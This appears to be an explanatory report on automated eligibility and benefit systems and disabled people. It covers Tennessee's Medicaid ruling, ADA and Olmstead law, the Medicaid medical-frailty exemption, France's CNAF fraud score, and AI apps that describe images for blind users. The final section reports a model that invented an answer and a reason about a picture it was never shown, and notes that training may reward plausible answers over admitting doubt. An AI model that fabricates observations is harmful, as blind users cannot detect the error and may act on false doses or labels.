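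The state also argued that a plain-English explanation made up for the vague citation. The State of Tennessee's *Post-Trial Brief* (2024) defended the old citation as lawful and said the issue was moot in any case. TennCare said that mentioning the grace period and the exception for late appeals would encourage people to delay. Crenshaw found no credible evidence for this worry, though it is plausible.

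The state won on modifications because the parties had framed the question as whether TennCare had any system for granting them. Crenshaw thought that it had one, "even if in name only", but that the system "all but guarantees that disabled enrollees slip through the cracks". The plaintiffs had not identified anyone who asked for in-person help and was refused. Crenshaw also excluded their expert, Peter Blanck, who had relied on cases the plaintiffs chose rather than a random sample. *Case Explainer* (Grusin and Edwards, 2024), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, quotes the criticism of the modifications system but omits the state's win on that question.

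### The remedy and the right to appeal

The plaintiffs wanted TennCare to reinstate people who had lost coverage until it had lawfully checked their eligibility, and to plan a reliable system of modifications. They did not ask for damages. Crenshaw postponed deciding whether the state could afford an injunction. He first required two serious attempts at in-person mediation, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. If mediation failed, he would hold a hearing on the remedy, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*.

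The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024) argued for restoring coverage retroactively and fixing the underlying problems, but the ruling did neither. The state then asked Judge Crenshaw to confirm that the ruling was not final, and the plaintiffs did not object. Under the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (19 September 2024), neither side can appeal until he enters a final judgment.

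### Screening people out and methods of administration

Title II of the ADA applies to state and local governments whether a person or software makes the decision. Section 504 applies to recipients of federal money, including every state Medicaid agency. Courts usually read the two laws together, although Section 504 bars discrimination "solely by reason of" disability and the ADA omits "solely".

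Under the ADA regulations, a public body may not use eligibility criteria that screen out disabled people, or tend to, unless it can show that the criteria are necessary for the service. A programme for disabled people can ask about disability. Suppose, though, that an agency counts frequent small medical purchases as suspicious when it scores people for fraud, and suspends benefits for those with the highest scores. People with chronic illnesses would tend to score higher, so the agency would have to show that it needed this criterion.

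The regulations also bar methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating, even if the agency did not intend to. This rule fits the Tennessee case especially well because the eligibility rules were generous to people who had moved off SSI, but the software did not apply them reliably. The regulations cover what a public body does through contractors, so hiring Deloitte did not exempt the state.

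Most claims about discriminatory effects need statistics comparing disabled people with others, but the Tennessee plaintiffs did not need them because the eligibility groups that TEDS missed existed largely for disabled people. It would be much harder to prove that a general renewal process removed disabled people more often than others, especially in a programme that doesn't record who is disabled.

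### Reasonable modification

A reasonable modification changes a rule or procedure for a particular person. For example, Grace's request to send documents by email would have changed how she proved her eligibility without changing who was eligible. Olson's category of "mitigating measures" has no legal significance if the person needs the help to use the programme.

It is less clear whether this rule could require the state to override a formula. A woman might ask the state to count night-time care that its questionnaire leaves out. She would call this a change to the assessment procedure, while the state would say she was asking for more of a benefit than it offers. Her case would be stronger if the programme already covered night-time care and the questionnaire failed to record it.

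### Olmstead and the risk of entering an institution

The fourth rule requires public bodies to provide services in the most integrated setting appropriate to a person's needs, which for many people is their own home.

The leading case is *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999). Lois Curtis and Elaine Wilson, who had mental illnesses and intellectual disabilities, stayed in a Georgia psychiatric hospital after the professionals treating them concluded they could live in the community. The Supreme Court held that keeping people in institutions without justification is discrimination, because it encourages the belief that disabled people are incapable or unworthy of community life and cuts residents off from family, work and friends. A state must offer community care when its professionals consider it appropriate, the person does not object, and the state can reasonably provide it given its resources and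 the needs of others.

Unlike Curtis and Wilson, who had already been in an institution, the plaintiffs in *M.R. v. Dreyfus*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2011 and amended in 2012, were still living at home. Washington State used an assessment to sort people into groups, each with a set number of home care hours. During a budget crisis in 2011, it cut those hours by about 10% on average without finding that anyone needed less help. The plaintiffs, who were disabled, asked for an injunction, arguing that with fewer hours they might have to move into institutions to get enough care.

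The Ninth Circuit ruled that the plaintiffs had to show that the cut created a serious risk of institutionalisation, but did not have to wait until they had moved into an institution or prove that a move was inevitable. This is probably the most useful ADA rule for someone challenging an allocation formula, because it depends on how the result affects the person, not on whether the calculation was correct. A man who loses four hours of help with housework may have no claim, but he may have one if those hours were the only time someone could turn him in bed.

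Other appeals courts have also accepted claims based on risk, but the Fifth Circuit rejected them in *United States v. Mississippi* (2023), reasoning that risk alone was not discrimination under Title II. The same cut could therefore be open to challenge in Washington but not in Texas.

### Fundamental alteration and cuts that affect everyone

A state can refuse a change that would fundamentally alter its programme. Four justices in *Olmstead* thought courts should consider a state's whole budget and its duties to other disabled people, because moving one person out of a hospital doesn't save the full cost of a bed while the ward stays open. They suggested that a state could meet its duty with an effective plan for moving people out of institutions and a waiting list that advanced at a reasonable pace.

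But the Tenth Circuit held in *Fisher v. Oklahoma Health Care Authority* (2003) that a state's financial difficulties do not by themselves prove a fundamental alteration. Oklahoma had limited people in a community programme to five prescriptions a month, while people in nursing homes had no such limit. Paying for prescriptions at home might also cost less than paying for a nursing home. An Idaho hearing officer used similar reasoning when restoring K.W.'s budget.

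A state can also argue that a limit does not discriminate because it is harsh on everyone. The best support for this argument is *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), which also came from Tennessee's Medicaid programme. The state planned to cut the number of hospital days it paid for from 20 to 14 a year. Among people who used hospital care, 27.4% of disabled people had needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of others. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the cut. It held that disabled people would still have meaningful access to the same 14 days, and that Section 504 did not guarantee them enough care for their needs.

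Someone who objects only that a formula gives too few hours will therefore struggle to win an ADA claim. They can use *Olmstead* to get around *Choate* if the shortage threatens to push them into an institution. Tennessee's failure with the SSI-related groups also differed from the 14-day limit in *Choate*, because it denied people benefits they already qualified for.

Courts disagree about whether, and how far, Section 504 covers unintended effects. In *Choate*, the Supreme Court assumed that it covers some. The Sixth Circuit, which includes Tennessee, held in *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019) that Section 504 does not prohibit disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than others. In Tennessee, a claim under the ADA's regulations may therefore be safer than one under Section 504.

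### Damages and who can sue

Plaintiffs usually don't have to prove intentional discrimination to get an injunction, but they do to get damages. Most federal appeals courts accept deliberate indifference as enough, meaning that officials knew a violation of someone's rights was substantially likely and failed to act. Years of delay in fixing known software errors might meet that test. An agency that never tested its formula could say it didn't know, which gives agencies a reason not to test. In *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a tougher standard that some courts had applied to disabled schoolchildren's claims, but it did not lower the usual one.

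Even a successful plaintiff may recover little, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) that damages for emotional distress are not available under Section 504. That excludes much of the harm of being left in bed or going without a bath.

*Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) made it harder for individuals to sue under the Medicaid Act. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that patients could not use the main federal civil rights statute to enforce Medicaid's requirement that they be free to choose any qualified provider. The majority reasoned that Congress must create an individual right in clear terms, and that conditions on federal funding rarely do so.

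*Medina* concerned a different provision from the one in the Tennessee case. Crenshaw relied on Sixth Circuit precedents that let people enforce the Medicaid Act's fair hearing requirement, and a state can now argue that *Medina* undermines them. Most of his findings would stand without that requirement, because wherever he found a Medicaid Act violation he also found a violation of constitutional due process, and people can sue directly under the ADA. A Medicaid rule with no equivalent in the Constitution or disability law is more vulnerable to this argument, because the federal government might be the only party able to enforce it.

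### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Health and Human Services strengthened its Section 504 rules in 2024. The rules now expressly covered a serious risk of institutionalisation, as well as websites and methods that discount the value of disabled people's lives. Texas and 16 other states sued that year, objecting to the integration provisions among other things. In December 2025 the department proposed a narrower amendment on whether gender dysphoria can count as a disability.

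Federal policy on disparate impact changed more sharply. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against it. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Neither step repealed the ADA's rule on methods of administration, but disabled people may have to enforce it themselves if federal lawyers bring fewer cases.

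In April 2025, the White House budget office also replaced its rules for federal agencies' use of AI. For "high-impact" uses, which include decisions about access to government services, agencies had a year to introduce testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal. The new rules dropped the earlier version's separate requirements on discrimination. They apply to federal agencies such as the Social Security Administration, but not to TennCare or other state programmes.

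### The EU AI Act and the UN convention

The European Union's AI Act regulates these systems before anyone has proved harm. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Developers must design such a system so that a human overseer can disregard or reverse its output, a power Australia's aged care assessors did not have over funding levels. Public bodies must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

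These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The Act may also not cover some of the software that has caused the most trouble, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. That describes Arkansas's classification and probably most of TEDS. It is less clear whether the definition excludes Idaho's regression.

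The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities applies to an agency's decision regardless of the software it uses. Under Article 19, disabled people have an equal right to choose where and with whom they live, and governments must provide access to support such as personal assistance. *Olmstead* gives more weight than the convention does to the judgment of the state's professionals. Both allow for limited resources, and the convention does so by letting governments introduce economic and social rights gradually. Australia and the EU have joined the convention. The United States signed it in 2009, but the Senate fell five votes short of approving it in 2012, so Americans cannot rely on it in court.

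The convention also requires governments to consult disabled people closely, through the organisations that represent them, when making policies that concern them. The ADA places no equivalent duty on a state designing a care formula.

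## Finding disabled people in official records

Tennessee's renewal software dropped some disabled people because their records lacked the markers of the groups that protected them. Other agencies also search official records for disabled people, and every such search misses some of them. The harm depends on what happens to those people next:

people harmed = people the search should find × share it misses × share the next step fails

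Suppose two agencies each have 10,000 people to find. One agency's search misses 20% of them, but its staff review every case and make mistakes with only 5% of the people missed, so 100 people are harmed. The other agency's search misses only 5%, but the agency leaves those people to prove their disability themselves. If half of them fail, 250 people are harmed. The formula also counts every harm equally, although a longer wait for a decision is usually less serious than losing health coverage.

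### Social Security's fast track

Since February 2008, the Social Security Administration has used a predictive model nationwide to identify new disability claims that it can probably approve quickly. The model, part of a process called Quick Disability Determinations (QDD), screens each application for a high chance of approval and for medical evidence that an examiner can probably get without delay.

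According to *Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022), within one working day of receiving a claim the model has flagged, a state agency assigns it to an examiner with experience of priority cases. Other claims may wait until an examiner is free. Examiners apply the usual definition of disability to flagged claims and can still refuse them.

| Fiscal year | Share of claims flagged | Median days, flagged claims | Median days, other claims |
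|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6.3% | 14 | 85 |
| 2017 | 6.7% | 13 | 83 |
| 2019 | 7.4% | 13 | 90 |
| 2020 | 7.1% | 13 | 100 |

The share of claims flagged is partly a policy choice. The agency set a target of 3.8% for 2009 and raised it in steps to a permanent 6.5% from 2015. A higher target puts more people on the fast track, but it also means flagging claims with a lower chance of approval. Examiners finished more than 40% of flagged claims within ten days, but about a quarter took 31 days or longer.

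A person the model misses joins the ordinary queue, where an examiner judges her claim by the same standard. In 2020 the median wait there was 100 days instead of 13, and for a dying applicant the extra 87 days may be a large part of the time she has left.

The model seems to find very ill people. Among adults who applied in fiscal 2015 and eventually won their claims, 32.1% of those it flagged died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others. But if the others outnumbered the flagged adults by about seven to one (32.1 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 7.1), then as many people died within a year outside the fast track as in it. Among all adult claims that year, unflagged claims outnumbered flagged ones by almost 17 to one. The ratio among approved adults was lower, since examiners presumably approve a smaller share of unflagged claims, but it may not have been far from seven. Not all the deaths outside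 the fast track are failures of the model, since some people will have died of accidents or illnesses that nobody could have predicted from the application.

Koudou and Dely worked for the agency, so their study is not an independent audit. They write that accuracy did not suffer as the fast track grew, but give no figures. They also don't report how many flagged claims examiners approved, or how many equally strong claims the model did not flag. The requirement for readily available evidence probably disadvantages people who rarely see a doctor. Outsiders would struggle to check this, because the federal data catalogue's entry for the Social Security Administration's *Predictive Model For Quick Decision (PMD)* offers no file to download.

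The Social Security Administration has a second fast track, Compassionate Allowances, which also uses technology to identify people with the most severe disabilities. Its *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* says the two processes let the agency approve some claims in days instead of months.

The ordinary queue has also become shorter. Gore reports in *Social Security Cuts Backlog of Disability Claims by 30%* that the average wait for an initial decision in 2026 was almost 45 days shorter than a year earlier. This helps the people the model misses, but it isn't evidence that AI shortened the wait, which also depends on the number of applications, the number of examiners and how they work.

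### The medical frailty exemption

If a Medicaid search misses a disabled person, she may lose her health insurance. Under the federal budget law of 2025, many adults aged 19 to 64 must meet a new requirement to get Medicaid from 1 January 2027. They must work, do community service or attend a work programme for 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, combine these activities, or earn above a set amount.

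KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) counts 44 states that must apply the work requirement. The requirement mainly covers adults who qualify for Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act's expansion. They qualify because their incomes are low and don't have to show that they are disabled, so a state may have no record of an enrollee's disability.

The law exempts people who are "medically frail", which covers anyone who:

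- is blind or disabled
- has a physical, intellectual or developmental disability that limits at least one activity of daily living, such as bathing
- has a substance use disorder
- has a "disabling" mental disorder
- has a "serious or complex" medical condition.

### How a state searches insurance claims

When a doctor treats a Medicaid patient, the doctor's office sends in a claim for payment with codes for the diagnosis and treatment. To find medically frail people, a state draws up a list of codes that could qualify someone. A program then searches each member's claims from a set period for those codes. States have to do this search before they ask the member for anything.

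Many Medicaid members get their coverage through private insurers, which have their own health records. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that these insurers are allowed to share members' health information with the state, including whether someone is medically frail, but not to decide who is exempt.

Here is how a search might go for five invented people, all of whom could be medically frail:

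| Person | Claims in the past 12 months | Search result |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with multiple sclerosis who has regular infusions | Several, coded as multiple sclerosis | Match |
| Man paralysed in a car crash nine years ago, now in stable health | None | No match |
| Woman with severe depression who has stopped seeing her doctor | None | No match |
| Man with an intellectual disability who had a chest infection | One, coded as a chest infection | No match |
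| Woman with lupus who joined Medicaid last month | None yet | No match |

The search finds only the first woman. It uses recent medical care as a proxy for disability, just as Idaho's formula used past spending as a proxy for need, and it misses people for similar reasons. The paralysed man may need a lot of daily help from his sister but very little from a doctor. The woman with depression is missing from the records partly because of her depression.

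KFF expects people with functional limitations or behavioural health conditions to be particularly hard to identify from claims. It also notes that new members have no claims on file and that doctors record conditions inconsistently. For example, a doctor treating a chest infection has little reason to add a code for the patient's intellectual disability.

### The June 2026 rule

On 1 June 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, issued a rule on how states should apply the exemption. Many states had expected to list serious conditions and exempt everyone who had one. The rule also required that the condition significantly impair the person's ability to work or do the other qualifying activities. A federal judge blocked this impairment test in October, but it illustrates the problem with using claims data to judge whether people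 can work, since the data was not collected for that purpose.

Claims record what a doctor did and why, but not whether the patient could stand at a till for four hours. CMS suggested that states could use an algorithm to turn claims into a score for how severe a person's condition is, or combine diagnosis codes with evidence of how much care the person had used. KFF mentions hospital stays, prescriptions and orders for medical equipment as possible evidence. Such a score would rise with the amount of care a person received, so a man whose epilepsy puts him in hospital twice a year would score higher than a man with equally bad epilepsy who lives two hours from a neurologist and manages at home.

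States also had a financial reason to be strict. CMS can audit their lists of conditions, and a state that exempts people with little evidence of impairment risks a penalty for wrongful awards. A cautious official would therefore leave doubtful conditions off the list, which would harm the people who have them.

The rule also bars states from considering records more than 12 months old. CMS says older information "may not reflect the individual's current condition". This makes sense for a broken hip or a cancer in remission, but much less for the man paralysed nine years ago, whose old hospital records are still accurate. The rule could have set a short limit for conditions that often pass and no limit for permanent ones.

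States must also verify the exemption again at least every 12 months, even for people whose disabilities are unlikely to change. Suppose a woman with cerebral palsy has an 80% chance of making at least one visit in any year that produces a qualifying code. If each year is independent of the others, the chance that five yearly searches all find her is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

She would have about a two-in-three chance of having to prove her disability herself at least once in those five years. In practice the years aren't independent, because someone who avoids doctors one year will probably avoid them the next. The burden would therefore fall on fewer people, who would face it repeatedly.

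### How far back to look

The length of the search also affects how many people it finds. Suppose that in one state a search of the past 24 months would exempt 30% of people, while a search of the past three months would exempt 10%. Out of every 100,000 people, 20,000 would be exempt only under the longer search, though their health is the same in either case. A 12-month search, the longest the federal rule allows, would exempt a share between the two.

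The longer search would be wrong about some of the 20,000, because some would have recovered and others might be able to work despite their condition. Some of the people the shorter search misses would keep their coverage because the state can find their jobs in wage records. For the rest, the next step is usually a letter. A state that can't verify that someone meets the requirement must send a notice and allow 30 days to respond, according to The Washington Times (2026).

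Arkansas's experience with a work requirement in 2018 suggests that many people will not respond. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Medicaid work requirements—and ‘medical frailty’ exemption—put health coverage in jeopardy*, the health economist Benjamin Sommers says that people only had to tick a box on a website, without sending documents, and that about a quarter did. Around 18,000 people lost coverage. Most of those who kept it did so because the state already had data on them.

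The Arkansas figures give a rough idea of how many people could lose coverage after a short search. If other records settled half of the 20,000 cases in the example, 10,000 people would have to respond themselves. At the Arkansas rate, 2,500 would respond and 7,500 would lose coverage. The response rate could be much higher in a state with clearer letters or a telephone line, and lower in a state that asked for medical evidence.

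### Self-declaration and doctors' notes

When records miss a disabled person, the easiest remedy is to let her state that she is medically frail. Throughout 2027, states may accept her word if they have no reliable information about her. From January 2028, they may accept it only once in each continuous period of enrolment, and after that she will need evidence. A woman who declares herself medically frail in 2028 and still has no recent claims in 2029 will therefore have to get documents, probably from a doctor.

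Getting a doctor's note can take longer than the 30 days she has to answer the notice. Adrianna McIntyre, who researches health policy at Harvard, says she felt fortunate to wait only two and a half months for her last primary care appointment. Doctors may also be unwilling to sign. KFF reports that when New Hampshire had a work requirement, patients struggled to get exemptions, often because their doctors resisted declaring them unable to work. That judgment requires knowledge of jobs as well as medicine, and a doctor who has seen a patient twice for her thyroid may not know whether she could work in a warehouse.

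Some people will not learn that they had to prove anything until it is too late. After states resumed Medicaid renewals in 2023, McIntyre and her colleagues surveyed people who had lost coverage. A quarter found out only when they tried to get care, most of them while picking up medicines at a pharmacy.

### The case for strict checks

CMS (2025) says the Medicaid work requirement aims to connect "able-bodied" adults with work, reduce improper enrolment and keep Medicaid sustainable. *US agency announces interim guidance on Medicaid work requirements* (Niasse, 2026) quotes an official who argues that these adults are crowding out the people the programme was originally meant for.

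That last argument matters to disabled people because hundreds of thousands of them have been on waiting lists for home care. It would be more convincing if the savings went to them, but the law that created the work requirements cuts federal Medicaid spending overall. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the requirements will reduce federal spending by $317 billion and leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

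A better argument for checking how a condition affects a person is that the same diagnosis can affect people differently. An exemption based on a diagnosis code treats a man with diabetes who runs a business the same as one who has lost his sight to the disease and can't find work. If the state also takes everyone's word that they qualify, some people who could meet the work requirement will avoid it by ticking a box, and a legislature that wants the requirement can reasonably object to that.

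Sommers replies that the law doesn't limit the exemption to people who can't work. Congress also exempted pregnant women and parents of children under 14, many of whom can work. He presumes that it exempted sick people because losing insurance is especially dangerous for them. He also says that far fewer people enrol fraudulently than are projected to lose coverage, and that the real purpose of the requirements is to save money.

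The two sides disagree about what the exemption is for, and a better search can't settle that. If it is for people unable to work, a code for diabetes is far too broad. If it is for people who would be in danger without insurance, the code is a reasonable guide, and it doesn't matter whether the man with the business has a job. A programmer needs to know which group the search is meant to find before anyone can say how accurate it is.

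### The October ruling

In June 2026, 26 states sued over the rule, arguing that CMS had added a condition that Congress had not set. LeadingAge's *Judge denies injunction in work requirements suit* reports that the court at first refused to halt the rule. On 29 October, a federal judge in Massachusetts sided with the states on the impairment test. Law360's *Judge Rejects Extra Hurdle For Medicaid Frailty Exemption* reports the judge's reason, which was that Congress had not delegated to the executive the decision about who is too frail to work. Two senior Democrats in Congress say CMS intends to appeal.

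The ruling leaves the work requirement in place (Rhoades, 2026, *Judge blocks CMS’ medical frailty rule*). Because it blocks the impairment test, states have a stronger case, at least for now, for exempting people based on a diagnosis code. This helps the woman whose claims show multiple sclerosis, since the state no longer has to ask whether she could work.

It does not help people who have no recent claims. The states had also challenged the limit on the age of claims, in *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), but the ruling may have left that limit in place. Even without the limit, a search of older claims would not find someone who has just joined Medicaid or whose doctor never recorded the disability.

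### Nebraska's first months

Nebraska began applying the requirement on 1 May 2026, eight months before it had to and a month before CMS issued its rule. By the end of August, more than 1,000 people had lost or been unable to get coverage because of the requirement, according to state figures in Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026).

The most detailed figures are preliminary and cover people whose coverage came up for renewal in July and August. More than nine in ten of those subject to the requirement qualified, which is a much better result than the Arkansas experience would suggest. The state refused to continue coverage for 533 people:

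| Reason | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not meet the requirement itself | 43 | 8% |
| Other reasons, mostly paperwork | 490 | 92% |

Some of the 490 may have been correctly denied coverage. Those who didn't send in the forms may have been working, been exempt, or had nothing to send because they didn't qualify. Amy Behnke, who heads an association of Nebraska health centres, thinks some of those who lost coverage were probably still eligible. To find out how many, the state would have to contact a sample of them and check.

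The figures also don't separate disabled people from everyone else, so they can't show how well Nebraska's search for medically frail people works. A disabled person who was missed by the search and didn't answer the letter would be counted as a paperwork case, as would a healthy person who forgot to send a pay slip. A state could test its search by checking its older claims for the people it removed, since someone whose 2022 records show a spinal injury is probably still disabled.

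*Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (Pradhan, 2026) reports that a hospital told Eli McCreary of Omaha that he had lost his Medicaid shortly after doctors diagnosed his kidney cancer. His case shows how much can depend on a single renewal, though not how often this happens.

### The choice states face by 11 December

On 13 November 2026, CMS gave states the option of a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. States that take it will still assess whether people meet the requirement or are exempt, but they will not refuse or remove anyone solely for failing it. States have until 11 December to choose, according to *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026).

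Under this option, disabled people whom the software overlooks will keep their coverage for six months, which gives the state a chance to discover its mistake but doesn't improve the search itself. A state could use the time to call some of the people it would have removed and ask why they hadn't responded. Tennessee had a similar pause during the pandemic but acted slowly for much of it. CMS is encouraging states to test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information, and to use data they already hold before asking members for more.

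The delay also shortens the period in which people can lose coverage but can still self-declare without limits. States that take the delay can start removing people in July 2027, and the limits on self-declaration begin in January 2028. Unless CMS moves that date too, the period will last six months in those states.

Before it announced the option, CMS estimated that 2.3 million people would lose Medicaid in 2027, rising to more than 3 million a year. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projected that between 4.9 and 10.1 million would lose it in 2028. The range is presumably wide partly because it is uncertain how well states will match their data. In the 2023 renewals, Sommers says, the share of people who lost coverage for procedural reasons was ten times higher in some states than in others.

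Technology can help states find disabled people in official records. CMS (2026) describes $200 million in federal grants for states' systems and administration, and more than $600 million in support from technology companies. Spending on automatic matching will most help people who already have plenty of records. For a paralysed man with no recent claims, someone will need to ask him a question he can answer, and the state will need to accept his answer.

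### A French score that selects people for checks

In France, by contrast, the people who may be harmed are those the search finds. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, uses an algorithm to give households risk scores, which help determine whom its local offices investigate. According to *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), published by the lawyers' union Syndicat des avocats de France, the algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores each month.

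The union says that receiving the disabled adults' allowance (AAH) raises a person's score, as do unemployment and a low income. Campaigners particularly object to the effect on AAH recipients who also work. One possible explanation is that people with earnings have more changes to report, and so more chances to make mistakes. If so, the score could be a fair prediction of errors and still cause disabled people to be investigated more often when they take a job.

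The fund says the score is only a decision aid. According to CNAF (2026), offices also select cases because of inconsistencies in the data or reports from partner organisations. A high score leads to a check, which may find that everything is in order. A check is less serious than an automatic cut, but it can still be frightening and time-consuming, especially for someone who has trouble with forms. A person with a low score is left alone, which is usually what they want, although a check might have revealed that the fund owed them money.

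CNAF brought in a new version of its model in January 2026. It accounts for a March 2025 reform, after which the fund began pre-filling people's incomes on their quarterly forms. CNAF (2025) reports that people rarely correct these figures downwards and most of the corrections are wrong. A household that lowers its income by €150 on at least two forms is 2.9 times as likely to be in the group the model targets. The fund planned to combine the old and new models until March 2027, because it looks back over two years of payments.

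The fund also published the source code of its current algorithm on 15 January 2026. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the new version as more transparent and describes an ethics committee and charter that the fund introduced in 2025. Campaigners welcomed the release but said it was not enough. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, says in *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. The group has also asked for the version used before January 2026 because it originally challenged that version.

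The campaigners' case is before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They allege direct and indirect discrimination, disproportionate use of personal data and a breach of Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. They want the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer would apply across the EU. In early 2026 the written stage was ending and the campaigners were waiting for a hearing.

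## AI that describes the world to blind people

Blind people can stop using an app that describes photographs if it doesn't help, whereas applicants for home care can't opt out of automated decisions. But blind users may not notice when a description is wrong, because often the only evidence is visual.

The best-known app of this kind is Be My Eyes, which grew out of an idea by Hans Jørgen Wiberg, a Danish furniture craftsman (SightCity, 2025). It began as a way to video-call a sighted volunteer. A blind person points their phone at a thermostat, for example, and the volunteer reads out the temperature. By April 2026 the app had 1 million users and 10 million volunteers, according to Be My Eyes (2026).

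In 2023 Be My Eyes added Be My AI, which sends a photo to a language model and returns a written description for the phone to read aloud. The user can then ask questions about the photo. Live video followed in December 2024, when OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users talk about whatever their phone's camera was showing. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) describes a similar Google feature for Android phones. People who wear Meta's smart glasses can call a Be My Eyes volunteer by voice, and in March 2026 the company added hands-free calls to friends, relatives and companies' support staff (Be My Eyes, 2026).

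### How a photograph becomes a sentence

These descriptions come from a vision-language model, which typically has three parts: an encoder, a projector and a language model (*Are We There Yet?* (2026)). The encoder usually divides the photo into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its colours, shapes and lettering. The projector converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then produces the answer a word or part of a word at a time, each time calculating what is likely to come next given the photo, the question and the answer so far. When the user asks a follow-up question, the app can send the model the photo again with the whole conversation.

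The calculation draws on patterns in the training data as well as on the photo. Suppose a man photographs a tin of pears, and tins of peaches are three times as common in the data. If his photo is so blurred that it makes pears only twice as likely as peaches, then

odds of peaches against pears = 3 × ½ = 1.5

and the likelier answer is "peaches". A sharp photo that made pears 100 times as likely would cut the odds to 0.03. A real model doesn't work through the sum in this form, but the example shows how a common product can displace the one in the picture. The sentence "This is a tin of peaches" also sounds the same whether the odds behind it are close or overwhelming.

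Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe images. One respondent, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, used an app that misidentified tinned pears as peaches.

A model can even answer questions about a picture it hasn't been given. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks, then repeated them with the images and videos removed. The model scored 53.6% with them and 6.6% without, so it does use pictures when it has them. But when asked, without the picture, whether a seated musician could reach the director, it answered that the director was too far away. It had invented both the answer and the reason, and a blind user would have had no way to tell this from a real observation.

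Training may encourage this. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when developers train models on people's ratings, plausible answers earn more reward than admissions of doubt. It adds that blind people have had little part in the training. The explanation is reasonable, but the study didn't test it.

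### What people do with the apps

Gonzalez Penuela and her or his colleagues' study is still the most detailed record of daily use.

In late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using a description app that researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and modelled on Microsoft's Seeing AI. They made 551 diary entries, about two-thirds of them in homes. A Paralympic athlete running on a treadmill used the app to check on her guide dog. A potter asked how his clay sculptures would look to a sighted person, and a man moving house asked which box had come from a particular shop. Eight people photographed their computer screens when their screen readers (programs that read a screen aloud) failed.

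The 20 participants rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.76 in the same team's earlier study of an older captioning system. All of the participants already used such apps, so beginners might have found the app harder to use.

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied Be My AI with 11 blind people. Of the 363 exchanges in their diaries, 286 (79%) were short and gave the person what they wanted. One woman learned what was outside her aeroplane window, while another took ten rounds to find the ranch dressing in her fridge. The app's replies were more than ten times as long as the users' messages, and six participants disliked that it gave a general description before they could ask their question.

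Users judged success themselves, so the 79% can include wrong answers that they believed. The researchers found a few such answers, mostly about microwave panels and washing machine knobs.

### Accuracy on blind people's photographs

In the GPT-4o study, the researchers compared the app's answers with the photos. About 92% of the first descriptions contained nothing false. The app did much worse on follow-up questions, even though the researchers counted only the 549 that the photo could answer:

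| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 311 | 57% |
| Partly or wholly false | 122 | 22% |
| App declined to answer | 59 | 11% |
| Incomplete, ignored or technical failure | 57 | 10% |

A one-sentence description can stick to what is obvious in the photo, but people tend to ask about less obvious details. People asked most often about text, and 35% of the answers to those questions contained something false, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

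Poor photo quality accounts for many mistakes. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 photos of household products that blind people had taken, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the product, the brand and the variety.

| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
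| With more than one flaw | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Sighted people could identify every product in the set, so the necessary information was there. The test is strict and counts "beans" as a failure for a tin labelled "kidney beans", so the error rates include omissions as well as false statements. Omissions still matter, since survey respondents complained most often about missing details, such as the name of a lipstick's colour.

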